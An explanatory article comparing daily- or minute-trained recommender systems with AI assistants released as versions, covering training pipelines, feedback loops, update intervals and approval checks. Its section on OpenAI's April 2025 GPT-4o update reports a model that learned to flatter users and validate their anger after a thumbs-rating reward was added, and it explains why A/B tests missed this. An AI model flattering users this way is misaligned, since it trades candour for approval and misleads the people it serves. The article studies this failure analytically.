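# Continuously Updated Recommenders and Release-Based AI Assistants

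## What does it mean to update a recommender or an AI assistant?

A recommender chooses which items to show each user, such as videos, posts, products or adverts. An AI assistant responds to requests in ordinary language by answering questions, writing text or code, or carrying out tasks on a computer. Both run on machine-learning models and change over time, partly in response to their users, but on very different schedules. Many recommenders train every day on what users did the day before, and some train within minutes. Most assistants use the same model for weeks or months, and conversations don't change it. The developer eventually replaces it with a newer one.

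TikTok's For You feed is an everyday example of a recommender. When a person watches a video to the end, likes it or swipes it away, TikTok treats the action as a signal. For every candidate video, its models estimate how likely the person is to like, share, finish or skip it, and combine the estimates into one score. TikTok then takes the highest-scoring videos, replaces any that are too similar to the videos next to them, and applies company rules, one of which excludes anything from an account holder under 16. The remaining videos go into the feed.

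Suppose someone asks an assistant such as ChatGPT for a week of vegetarian dinners, complains that the recipes take too long, and gets quicker ones. The second list is better because the model's input now includes the complaint, but the model itself has not changed.

### Weights, training and release

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the strengths of connections between nodes in the model's network. Training sets these weights. The model produces an output, and the training procedure measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. For a recommender, one training example might be a record of one video shown to one user and what the user did.

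Training an assistant involves more stages than training a recommender. In pre-training, the model is trained on a huge amount of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, each answer receives a score, called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

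Serving means running the trained model for users. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment, which staff can test, serve or return to if a later copy turns out badly. A release is a version that the developer has approved and put into service. Users interact with a larger system that includes the model. The safety report gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, filters, web access and other software.

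Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for engineers, separates static training (train once, then serve the same model for a while) from dynamic training (train continuously or often, and usually serve the newest model). Its example is a model that predicts who will buy flowers. If the model is trained on sales from July and August and never updated, its predictions will be terrible around Valentine's Day. Dynamic training fixes this but takes more work: "You must build, test, and release a new product all the time." So a recommender that retrains daily still has releases, though they are small and frequent.

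The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a four-step process for assistants: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers collect feedback and train new versions separately from the model that is serving users. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. According to *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), production assistants "overwhelmingly" keep their weights frozen and rely on text that the model reads.

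### Input, weights and objective

If a system gives a user different outputs on Monday and Tuesday, the difference may be due to chance, since assistants usually pick their words partly at random. Otherwise, the cause lies in one of three places.

When a recommender or an AI assistant starts behaving differently, its input, its weights, or its objective and design may have changed. The input is whatever the model receives before it produces an output, such as recent clicks, the conversation so far, or stored notes about the user. The weights change when the developer trains the model further or swaps in another checkpoint. The objective and design, which staff can change, are what the system aims at, the rules that constrain it, and the software around the model.

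The objective is the easiest of these to overlook, and LinkedIn's feed shows how much it can do by itself. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe a model that predicts several actions for each post. Among them are a "long dwell" (staying on the post beyond a set time) and a "contribution" (a like, comment or share). An objective function then combines the predictions. In its simplest form:

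score = a × P(long dwell) + b × P(contribution)

In an invented example, post A has a 0.30 chance of a long dwell and a 0.10 chance of a contribution, while post B has 0.50 and 0.04. With a = 1 and b = 5, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.70, so A comes first. If staff cut b to 2, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.58, so B comes first. The user has done nothing new and the model's predictions are the same, so the order changes only because the company values contributions less.

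Real recommenders have all three layers, and each changes at its own pace. *TransAct* (Xia, Badani and colleagues, 2023) describes Pinterest's home-feed model, which read each user's latest 100 actions in real time, along with a summary of longer-term tastes that the company recomputed in batches, typically daily. Engineers retrained the weights from scratch twice a week. They also set how much each training example counted, based on the user's activity, location and gender, and adjusted this to "specific business needs", which follow no fixed schedule. LinkedIn's model reads up to 1,000 of a member's most recent post impressions, and its weights are trained daily on new interactions.

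Assistants have the same layers, but these change at different speeds, as a failure at OpenAI in April 2025 showed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update was one of five major ones in just under a year. Its rollout finished on a Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night, staff edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours. Throughout this period, each message a user typed changed the input to that user's own conversation within seconds.

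The system prompt is a borderline case. The model reads it as input, but staff write it and it reaches every user, so it belongs with the design. Changes to objectives also take effect at different times. A new value of b in LinkedIn's formula, like an edited system prompt, takes effect on the next request, whereas a new mix of reward signals affects users only after the developer has trained and released new weights.

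Writers on AI agents make much the same distinctions. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) separates the model, the "harness" (the code, instructions and tools that every copy of an agent shares) and the context, which can differ between users. It counts improvement in any of the three as continual learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term broadly, covering memory systems and skill libraries outside the model as well as weights. The older, narrower sense, which counts only changes to the weights, is more useful for a comparison with recommenders. Under the broad sense, any assistant that saves a note about a user already learns continually, which obscures the difference between saving a note and retraining a model.

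*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) measures how much search ad ranking worsens when the summary of a user's history is out of date, and when the model's weights are. Old weights had a much larger effect. A six-month-old checkpoint lost 3.40 points of the model's gain, and the paper concludes that regular retraining matters far more than constantly refreshing the summaries. However, six months is a long time to leave a recommender untrained, and a summary of a long history is bound to age slowly. A user's last few minutes of behaviour can matter more than a long-term summary. When Xia and colleagues removed the component that reads the latest 100 actions, the model's score for placing pins that users went on to save among its top three fell by 8.59%, compared with 2.46% when they removed the long-term summary.

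Pinterest still had to retrain its model even though the model received users' recent actions as input. In a live test with fixed weights, the new model's advantage in engagement shrank over two weeks. The weights encode how users' recent actions relate to what they do next, and that relation also changes over time.

Changes to the input are also easier to undo than changes to the weights. If a stored document causes harm, staff can delete it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights once a model has learned it. Staff can return to an older checkpoint, as OpenAI did, but they also lose any improvements from the update.

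### The feedback loop

In both kinds of system, outputs affect what people do, which affects later outputs. This cycle has five steps. Netflix is a good example because *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that composes the entire Netflix homepage much as a language model composes an answer.

1. Show an output. Netflix displays a page of films and series; ChatGPT writes a reply.
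2. Record the reaction. A viewer finishes a series in one night, or starts a film and gives up. A ChatGPT user clicks thumbs-down, or types a correction.
3. Turn the record into a training signal or a stored fact. Netflix gives the binge-watched series a higher reward than a film that someone watched for ten minutes, and gives an abandoned title a negative one. OpenAI can turn thumbs into a reward signal, and ChatGPT's memory can keep a note that the user is vegetarian.
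4. Update. Training adjusts the weights, or the system saves the fact where the model will read it.
5. Serve again. The changed system produces the next page or reply, and people react to that.

At the third step, information is either stored as a fact or used as a training signal. A stored fact can change the next output, usually for one person, whereas a training signal has no effect until there are new weights, and then it normally changes outputs for everyone.

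The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) draws the same cycle with three arrows, from user to data, from data to model and from model back to user, and warns that it can become self-reinforcing. This can happen because people can react only to what the system has shown them. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) studies recommenders that retrain after each round on all the data so far, so each round of recommendations depends on ratings collected in earlier rounds. Placement also biases the data, because items at the top of a page get more attention whether or not they belong there. Pinterest shuffles the order of pins in a very small share of sessions so that it can evaluate its models on data without this bias. Wang and colleagues at Netflix see a risk that the model will degenerate if it trains repeatedly on pages that its own earlier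 versions produced.

An assistant's record of user feedback is similarly incomplete, because users can rate only the replies the model wrote. But they can also type what a reply should have said, which gives more information than skipping a video.

### Four measures of a tight loop

Loops of this kind can be tight or slack, and four measures separate the ways in which they differ.

*Delay* is the time from a user's reaction to a change in the system's behaviour, and one product can have several delays. When a Netflix viewer scrolls down, the model takes as input what the viewer has just done on the rows above before it generates the next ones, so recommendations can change within the visit. Daily training updates the model's weights, mixing the latest day's data with a sample of older data to prevent catastrophic forgetting (the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material).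 Monolith, a training system from TikTok's developer ByteDance, shortens the delay for weights to minutes. For an assistant, the delay for weights is at least the wait for the next release, and outsiders often cannot tell how long that is because developers disclose little about when they change a model.

The *live share* is how much of an update comes from the reactions of real users. For Netflix's model, it is nearly the whole update. Even its initial training uses pages that viewers responded to positively. ChatGPT's weights come from pre-training, example answers written by people or other models, and a mixture of reward signals that covers correctness and safety as well as user ratings. A small live share can still have a large effect. OpenAI believes that the changes in its April 2025 update, including a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward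 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

*Scope* is whether a change affects one user or everyone. Changes to memory mostly affect one user, while changes to weights mostly affect everyone. Chase notes that developers could in theory train a small set of extra weights for each person, but that they mostly train for the agent as a whole. Scope does not order feedback loops from loose to tight as neatly as the other measures do. A loop limited to one person can follow that person closely without affecting anyone else. In a loop that updates shared weights, each reaction is diluted among millions, and the resulting change also affects people who never reacted.

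*Approval* is whether a person or a test must clear a change before it reaches users. Recommenders that update quickly can require approval too. *Trinity* (2026), a recommendation framework for users with little history, compares each newly trained checkpoint with the one in service. The new one goes live only if it is better at ranking items that users click above items that they ignore, and if it predicts the number of clicks about as accurately as the old one. No human has to review the change, and neither test measures whether the recommendations are good for anyone. OpenAI's process in 2025 was slower and broader, with automated evaluations, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety tests and then an A/B test on a small group of users. People made the final decision, and in April they overrode the testers who had said that the model felt slightly off.

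A system can be close to continuous updating on one measure and far from it on another. An assistant that remembers a user's diet by the next conversation has a short delay, but the change affects only that user and doesn't alter the model's weights. On which of the four measures are assistants becoming more like recommenders?

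## How does a recommender keep learning from the people who use it?

In online training, a model keeps training on fresh user data while it is in service, which gives the shortest delays between a user's reaction and a change in the weights. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance does this, in enough detail to follow a single click through the whole process. ByteDance built Monolith into BytePlus Recommend, a recommendation product for other businesses, and tested it on one of its own advertising models.

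### One click through Monolith

Suppose a shopping app that uses Monolith shows someone a pair of boots. To rank its products, the app's model server (the machine that runs the model for users) gathers features, the facts that the model takes as input, such as the shopper's ID and the product's ID. The server writes these features to a log. When the shopper taps on the boots, the app writes the tap to a second log. The model can't be trained on either record alone, because a training example must combine the features used to rank the boots with the shopper's response.

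A program called the joiner matches each user action with the features recorded for the request that led to it. It uses a unique key attached to each request, because records can arrive out of order. An action may also arrive days after the request. Someone may look at boots on Monday and buy them on Thursday, and the features of everything users saw in between would not fit in memory. So the joiner keeps recent features in memory, moves older ones to disk, and searches both when an action arrives.

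Most items get no reaction, so the joiner throws away many of the non-clicks to keep them from swamping the clicks. This makes clicks look more common than they are, and Monolith has to correct for it. LinkedIn's earlier feed model had the same problem, since it kept only a random tenth of the posts that members saw and didn't click, according to Hertel and colleagues. If 2 posts in 100 get a click, discarding nine-tenths of the other 98 leaves 2 clicks among roughly 12 examples. A model trained on those will predict a 17% chance of a click instead of 2%. Multiplying the predicted odds by one-tenth when the model serves users corrects this, turning 2 to 9.8 back into 2 to 98.

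The joined record goes into a third log as a training example. A training server reads it and fetches the relevant weights from the training parameter servers, which store the copy of the weights being trained. It calculates how the example should change those weights and sends the changes back. The model server takes its weights from a separate set of machines, the serving parameter servers, so the tap can affect what the app shows shoppers only after Monolith copies the changed weights there.

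Monolith also saves its training examples for batch training, in which a model trains on past data. ByteDance's engineers use batch training when they change a model's architecture and have to train the new version. Once the new version is in service, it switches to online training.

### A row for each user and item, and a network for everyone

Copying the weights is difficult because ByteDance's models usually take up several terabytes and must keep ranking while new weights arrive. Monolith therefore copies two kinds of weights on different schedules.

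Most of a recommender's weights are in embedding tables. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents one thing, and a table has one row for each user, each item, or each value of some other feature. Engineers call these rows sparse parameters because each training example involves only a few of them, such as the row for a shopper and the row for a pair of boots. The dense parameters are the weights of the neural network that turns those rows into a prediction, and every request goes through the same network.

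A tap on the boots therefore changes a few rows and slightly adjusts the shared network. The change to the shopper's row mainly affects the shopper, but the change to the boots' row affects everyone who might see the boots, so even a sparse update can affect many people.

Monolith tracks which rows training has changed since the last copy and sends only those rows to the serving machines every few minutes. It sends the dense parameters once a day, when traffic is lowest, so for most of the day fresh rows feed into a network that is hours old. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious loss from this mismatch, which they attributed to the dense parameters changing much more slowly than the rows.

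They also work out how much data the frequent copying involves. If 100,000 rows change in a minute, and each row has 1,024 numbers that take up 4 bytes each, the total is

100,000 × 1,024 × 4 bytes ≈ 400 megabytes a minute,

which is a light load for a data centre. But the 100,000 is a supposition, and it may be low. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, measured a production system at ByteDance and found that more than 10% of the embedding parameters changed within ten minutes. For a table of just one terabyte, that would be 100 gigabytes every ten minutes, or 25 times the traffic in the Monolith sum. At 200 terabytes, a size that Kuaishou (a Chinese short-video company) has reported, a tenth of the table takes over 26 minutes to cross a 100-gigabit network. The update is then well out of date when it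 lands. Yu and colleagues propose training small corrections to the tables on the serving machines themselves, whose processors were never more than about 20% busy. They tried this on a test cluster, not on live users.

To keep its tables from growing without limit, Monolith gives no row to an ID that has appeared only a handful of times, and it deletes rows that have gone unused for a set period. Every remaining ID gets its own row. Many earlier systems saved memory by letting unrelated IDs share a row, so one person's taps could alter the row used for a stranger. ByteDance's models predicted better when each ID had its own row.

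### What a shorter interval gains

Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of speed using AUC, a standard score for how well a model ranks items. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen advert that a user clicked than to a randomly chosen one that a user ignored, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

The test data came from the advertising company Criteo, which has published seven days of advert displays and clicks in chronological order. Liu and colleagues first trained a model on the first five days as a batch. They then split the last two days into 10, 50 or 100 pieces, to imitate copying new weights to users about every 5 hours, every hour or every 30 minutes. For each piece in turn, they copied the current weights to the serving model, scored its predictions on that piece, and only then updated the training model with it. The serving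 model was therefore always tested on data that had not yet been used for training.

The average AUC was 79.66% with a 5-hour interval, 79.78% with a 1-hour interval, and 79.80% with a 30-minute interval. A model that stopped learning after the fifth day scored about 79.4%, so online training clearly helped. However, the 5-hour interval already delivered about two-thirds of the gain, and going from an hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, and ByteDance copies rows every few minutes. The Criteo experiment tested no interval shorter than 30 minutes, and the gains were already flattening by then, so it is good evidence for online training but much weaker evidence for copying every few minutes.

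ByteDance also ran a seven-day live A/B test on one of its advertising models, comparing online training with batch training. The reported improvement in AUC was between 14% and 18% every day. On the Criteo data, the best online result beat the batch model by less than half of one percent, so the live gain is about thirty times as large or more. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they computed the percentage or how old the batch model's weights were. A stale model may lose more accuracy in live advertising than on two days of public data, or the percentage may refer to something other than the raw AUC. The live test is decent evidence that online training helped, but it doesn't reliably show the size of the improvement.

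Later measurements haven't settled how much frequent updates help, either. In an hour-long test on Criteo data, Yu and colleagues found that a model without updates scored 2.24% worse than one updated every ten minutes. The loss was 1.29% on ByteDance's own data and 0.19% on a third dataset. The ByteDance loss over one hour was several times what Liu and colleagues had measured over two days on data from the same company. The two groups used different models and procedures, and the value of frequent updates evidently depends a lot on such choices.

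Yu and colleagues cite industry studies in which AUC gains of only 0.03% to 0.07% raised revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%.

Another result from Monolith suggests that some staleness is harmless. ByteDance backs up the training weights only once a day, so a machine that fails loses everything it learned since the last backup. Liu and colleagues give an example with 1,000 machines, 15 million daily users, and a 0.01% chance that a given machine fails on a given day. One machine then fails every ten days, and the system loses a day's worth of learning about roughly 15,000 users. They had expected to need more frequent backups but found almost no loss of quality without them. However, an average over 15 million users would barely change even if recommendations got worse for those 15,000.

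### Concept drift

ByteDance updates its recommender so quickly because of concept drift, which means that the pattern a model has to predict changes over time, as it did in Pinterest's test with fixed weights. Liu and colleagues write that the patterns in language and images "barely develop in a time scale of centuries", while a user can lose interest in a topic from one minute to the next.

As a claim about language, this is too strong, since people coin new words every year. But the argument needs only a weaker claim. A model that has learned grammar and the meanings of common words can go on using nearly all of it for years, and a model that has learned which videos people finish this month can't. (Facts about the world, which an assistant also needs, can change overnight.)

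One person's shifting interests don't by themselves justify training a recommender minute by minute, because the model can follow them through its input. Netflix's homepage model does this between its daily updates. Wang and colleagues found that the influence of a viewer's latest actions faded after a day or two, as long-term tastes took over again.

The case for fast training is stronger when the catalogue or the crowd's behaviour changes. A product that went on sale this morning has an untrained embedding or none at all, and knowing more about the shopper doesn't fix that. When a song suddenly takes off, the evidence is in other people's behaviour, which no single listener's history contains. But fast training has substitutes here too. LinkedIn feeds its model the current popularity of each post, which improved the AUC for predicting long dwells by 2.5%. Netflix builds part of each title's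 embedding from information such as its synopsis, cast and transcript, so the model can use that information before anyone has watched the title. The benefit of fast training must depend on how good these substitutes are, which may be one reason platforms update their models at such different intervals.

### Update intervals in 2025 and 2026

Since Monolith, several large platforms have adopted generative recommenders, which, like Netflix's homepage model, borrow the design of language models. A conventional recommender scores items from a list, while a generative one typically gives each item a short code and generates the codes of the items it recommends, piece by piece. Some companies have adopted this design without the slow update schedule of language models.

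Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, tested a generative recommender that starts an update every ten minutes. Each update takes tens of minutes to finish, so the model in service has usually trained on events from less than an hour ago (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, *Gryphon-v2*, 2026). Monolith's shared network is updated less often and gets new weights once a day.

*Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes an advertising model at Kuaishou that trains continually on small batches of data and sends new weights to the serving machines in real time. Kuaishou's recommender for adverts in live streams also trains continually and periodically copies its weights to the serving machines, according to *TAGR* (2026).

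*RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such updates. It describes the system that serves Kuaishou's generative recommenders to an average of 400 million people a day. Servers there receive new weights around the clock, at a peak rate of 107 updates a minute. That rate is for the whole cluster, so any one model may change less often. In the busiest hour, each server received 346 gigabytes of new weights. One of Kuaishou's larger models has 4 billion parameters, or 16 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, so the traffic was equivalent to about twenty complete copies of that model. This comparison is rough, because a server's traffic may be for other models.

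Kuaishou had to build new software to make this possible, because systems for serving language models are often designed on the assumption that the weights stay the same while a server process runs. Kuaishou's servers prepare the new version of the model alongside the old one, briefly hold new requests while earlier ones finish, and then switch. An earlier method rebuilt the whole serving program for each update, and the slowest responses took two to three times as long during each rebuild.

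Netflix and LinkedIn update more slowly, once a day. Wang and colleagues say that retraining Netflix's model from scratch every day would cost too much, so each day's training continues from the previous day's checkpoint, and Netflix does a full retraining on a long stretch of history less often. LinkedIn's daily update computes the model's errors only on new interactions.

These models borrow the language-model design but learn from user behaviour, while others start from an actual language model. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a YouTube recommender that began as a version of Google's Gemini. YouTube trained it further on video descriptions and viewing histories, and now fine-tunes it continuously on new engagement. It learns from about 250 million examples a day, while the conventional model used alongside it needs several billion.

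A model of this kind can't use Monolith's method of sending only the rows that changed. The neural network holds 90% of the parameters in the Gemini-based model, and each round of training can alter most of that network. In YouTube's conventional model, the network holds only 0.4% of the parameters, and embedding tables hold nearly all the rest. Frequent updates to the Gemini-based model are still practical because the whole model is much smaller. Its roughly 4.2 billion parameters take up about 17 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, compared with terabytes for ByteDance's tables.

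In other recommenders, the language-model part changes slowly. *GenRec* (2026) describes a second Netflix recommender, built on a general language model that the company updates "relatively infrequently" and trains for ranking in a separate phase. *TGR* (2026) describes a system that keeps up with its users mostly through its input. A separate reasoning model keeps refreshing stored records that the recommender reads, some of them within seconds. The engineers retrain the models and publish new checkpoints on a slower schedule, for example weekly.

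So the language-model design doesn't by itself make a recommender update less often. Updates become rarer when a company maintains a large general-purpose model underneath the recommender, but even then the company can train the recommending part more often, as YouTube does.

It is less clear whether the fastest schedules are worthwhile. In Yandex's A/B test, which gave the new model to 8% of eligible users, the number of active listeners rose by 1.41%. But the new model also replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages, and Lipkina and colleagues say the test can't separate the effect of the frequent updates from the effects of the other changes.

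### What staff still decide

People choose the target a recommender trains towards, even when it trains on clicks every few minutes. At YouTube, a handcrafted reward determines how much each click counts. Netflix's staff use A/B tests to tune their reward system so that it tracks viewers' long-term satisfaction and not just their immediate behaviour. They can also overrule the model. If they want the row of popular games in second place, the software blocks every other row from that position. Kuaishou has tried about twenty variants of the procedure for choosing which candidate items to keep at each step of generation.

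Daily training can improve a model with a given architecture, but people also have to choose the architecture. LinkedIn deployed its current feed model, a complete rewrite, after A/B tests in which members spent 2.10% more time on the feed and liked, commented or reshared 3.52% more. Its engineers had earlier tried a language model that read posts and a member's history as text and answered questions such as whether the member would click. The results on stored data were promising, but the model never beat the existing one with live users, so the engineers abandoned it. It fell short partly because it made poor use of numbers such as like counts and had difficulty estimating how close two members were.

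An A/B test can also reveal unintended changes. Netflix tested five variants of its new homepage model over 14 days, and the best one raised the company's main engagement measure by 0.24%, a large gain for Netflix. The mix of new and established titles also shifted, as did the mix of series and films. Wang and colleagues don't think these shifts are necessarily bad, but they plan to find the causes and adjust the system where the mix isn't what Netflix wants.

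These A/B tests are mostly used to approve a design and training method, because in a system that updates this often, the weights that began a test are out of service long before it ends. LinkedIn's published results come from a version of the model without daily updates, although early trials of the updates on a small share of traffic showed further gains. At Kuaishou, each new set of weights has to pass an automatic check before it reaches users, but the check is for compatibility with the serving software.

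## How does an AI assistant change from one release to the next?

OpenAI approves each new set of weights separately, whereas staff at a company like Kuaishou approve a training method, and new weights then reach users around the clock. OpenAI described its approval process for ChatGPT in May 2025, after one approval had gone badly wrong.

### From base model to rollout

An update starts with a pre-trained base model, which engineers then fine-tune on example answers. OpenAI does not mention user behaviour in either step.

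Users first influence the model at the next step, reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scores the model's responses with a mixture of reward signals. These include whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Staff decide which signals to include and how much each one counts.

ByteDance's Monolith trains directly on shoppers' actions, such as taps, on products the app has shown them. A thumbs-up can't be used as a reward this directly, because during reinforcement learning ChatGPT's next model writes new responses that no user has seen or rated. The usual solution is to train a second model on past ratings to predict how users would rate each new response, and to use that prediction as the reward. OpenAI doesn't say whether it does this.

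Engineers often test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them into one candidate model. The candidate has to get through several checks:

- Offline evaluations are sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat and personality, which OpenAI treats as a proxy for how useful the model will be.
- In spot checks, which OpenAI also calls "vibe checks", experienced staff spend time talking to the model and judge how it comes across.
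- Safety evaluations can block a launch. In early 2025 they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, along with high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress.
- For the most capable models, staff also test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and people inside and outside the company try to provoke bad behaviour.

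The last check before release again involves users, through an A/B test on a small number of them. OpenAI compares thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These reactions don't adjust the weights, but they help OpenAI decide whether to release them.

After the rollout, staff watch how people use the new model and what they complain about, which gives users a third way to influence the next version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the August 2024 update to GPT-4o described the new version as one that "ChatGPT users tend to prefer" and said that the team kept changing the model partly in response to user feedback.

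### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that went wrong combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. They were meant to make better use of user feedback and memory and add fresher data, among other things. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

The combined model did well on most offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' concerns.

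The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. In Friday's release note, OpenAI told users that "subtle changes" would make GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. By Sunday 27 April, staff had seen enough flattery to change the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The faulty weights had been in use for four or five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

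OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not allowing for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A few days later, OpenAI gave a more mechanical explanation, saying that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal. It added that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

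Changes that are harmless on their own can together lead training to favour flattery over candour. Suppose, as an invented example, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the reward, the candid answer gets 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If approval makes up 40%, the candid answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. Two changes that each move 20% of the weight to approval would both pass when tested separately, but combining them would give the flattering answer the higher reward.

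The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it counted thumbs ratings and preferences, which are close to what the new reward signal had just trained the model to raise. A model that has learned to please users will probably also please the users in the test. OpenAI criticized its A/B tests more mildly, saying they lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

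It isn't clear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. Simon Willison, a programmer writing on the day OpenAI published its second account, was surprised that this seemed to be the first time the ratings had influenced the model in this way, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first account said the company already used the ratings to teach its models. These statements can both be true if earlier models learned from the ratings by some other method, or if the April signal was added to an older one.

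OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, would be able to block a launch even when the A/B results were good.
- Sycophancy tests would join the launch checks, and the judgement of hands-on testers would count for more.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- The company would revise how it collects and uses feedback, so that long-term satisfaction weighed heavily.
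- Users would be able to choose between several default personalities.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Outsiders can check only a few of these promises. By January 2026 users could pick a base style and tone in ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI has been less consistent in keeping its promise about announcements. It listed known problems with a June 2025 voice update, but described a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then ChatGPT's fast everyday model, in one sentence that mentioned no limitations. OpenAI recorded further changes to ChatGPT's model on 24 June and 6 August 2026 in its *Changelog* for developers without saying what was different, and its model release notes have no entry for either date. It may have described these changes elsewhere.

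Releasing ChatGPT's model in versions delayed the influence of live feedback on its weights but didn't prevent it. The delay helped that weekend because the model didn't learn from the thumbs-up clicks of people who enjoyed its flattery, as a recommender that trains every few minutes would have. OpenAI also had an earlier version ready to restore. It used the same remedy in June 2025, when it withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had found a rise in flagged content.

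### How often new versions arrived in 2026

The table gives the main text models that the three largest American developers released in 2026 and the number of days between releases. OpenAI's dates are from its developer changelog. Most of the others are from Anthropic's *Release notes* and Google's *Release Notes* for the Gemini app. The latest two Claude dates are from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google's November dates are the dates of Kavukcuoglu's (2026) announcements of the first models of a new generation in the table: *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

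| Model line | Versions and dates in 2026 | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, flagships | GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (24 April), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) | 50, 76, 56, 75 |
| OpenAI, smaller models | GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17 March), GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna (9 July), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September), GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October), GPT-6.2 Sol (17 November) | 114, 75, 7, 27, 22 |
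| OpenAI, the model in ordinary ChatGPT chats | 10 February, 3 March, 16 March, 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October, 24 November | 21, 13, 50, 23, 27, 43, 62, 48 |
| Claude Opus | 4.6 (5 February), 4.7 (16 April), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 July), 5.5 (22 September) | 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.6 (17 February), 5 (30 June) | 133 |
| Claude Fable | 5 (9 June), 5.1 (1 September), 5.2 (9 November) | 84, 69 |
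| Gemini 3 series | 3.1 Pro (19 February), 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.6 Flash (21 July) | 89, 63 |
| Gemini 4 series | Carbon (10 November), Hydrogen (12 November), Neon (18 November) | 2, 6 |

Counting all of a company's launches overstates how often any one user's model changes. Anthropic launched at least ten Claude models between 5 February and 9 November, or one a month on average, but someone who always used the newest Opus got a new version only every 57 days. OpenAI released a new flagship every 64 days on average. Google launched three models in November, two and six days apart, but they were for different uses and didn't replace one another.

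The ChatGPT row comes closest to what most people mean by "the model changed". It tracks a name that developers can use to reach whichever model ChatGPT currently uses for everyday conversation. OpenAI pointed the name at a new snapshot, a fixed version of the model, nine times between February and November, 36 days apart on average. Some of those changes introduced a new generation and others adjusted an existing model. The name followed ChatGPT's fast "Instant" model until June and, from August, the newest model for paying users, so the row doesn't describe everyone's experience. Since October, for example, paying users have had GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats while free users have had GPT-6 Luna.

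OpenAI updated ChatGPT's everyday model about 40% more often in 2026 than it updated GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025. Its release notes list six GPT-4o updates in that earlier period, with gaps of 22, 78, 70, 57 and 29 days, an average of 51. Counting only major updates, GPT-4o had five in just under a year, or one about every ten weeks, which would make the 2026 rate about twice as high. The 40% estimate is fairer because the ChatGPT row also includes small updates. ChatGPT's model now gets one update about every 36 days, while LinkedIn's feed model gets one every day.

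A new version doesn't reach everyone at once. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol to developers, and in ChatGPT's separate modes for office work and coding, on 22 September. It began to reach ordinary chats on 7 October, according to the company's *ChatGPT release notes*. Free users got GPT-6 Luna the next day.

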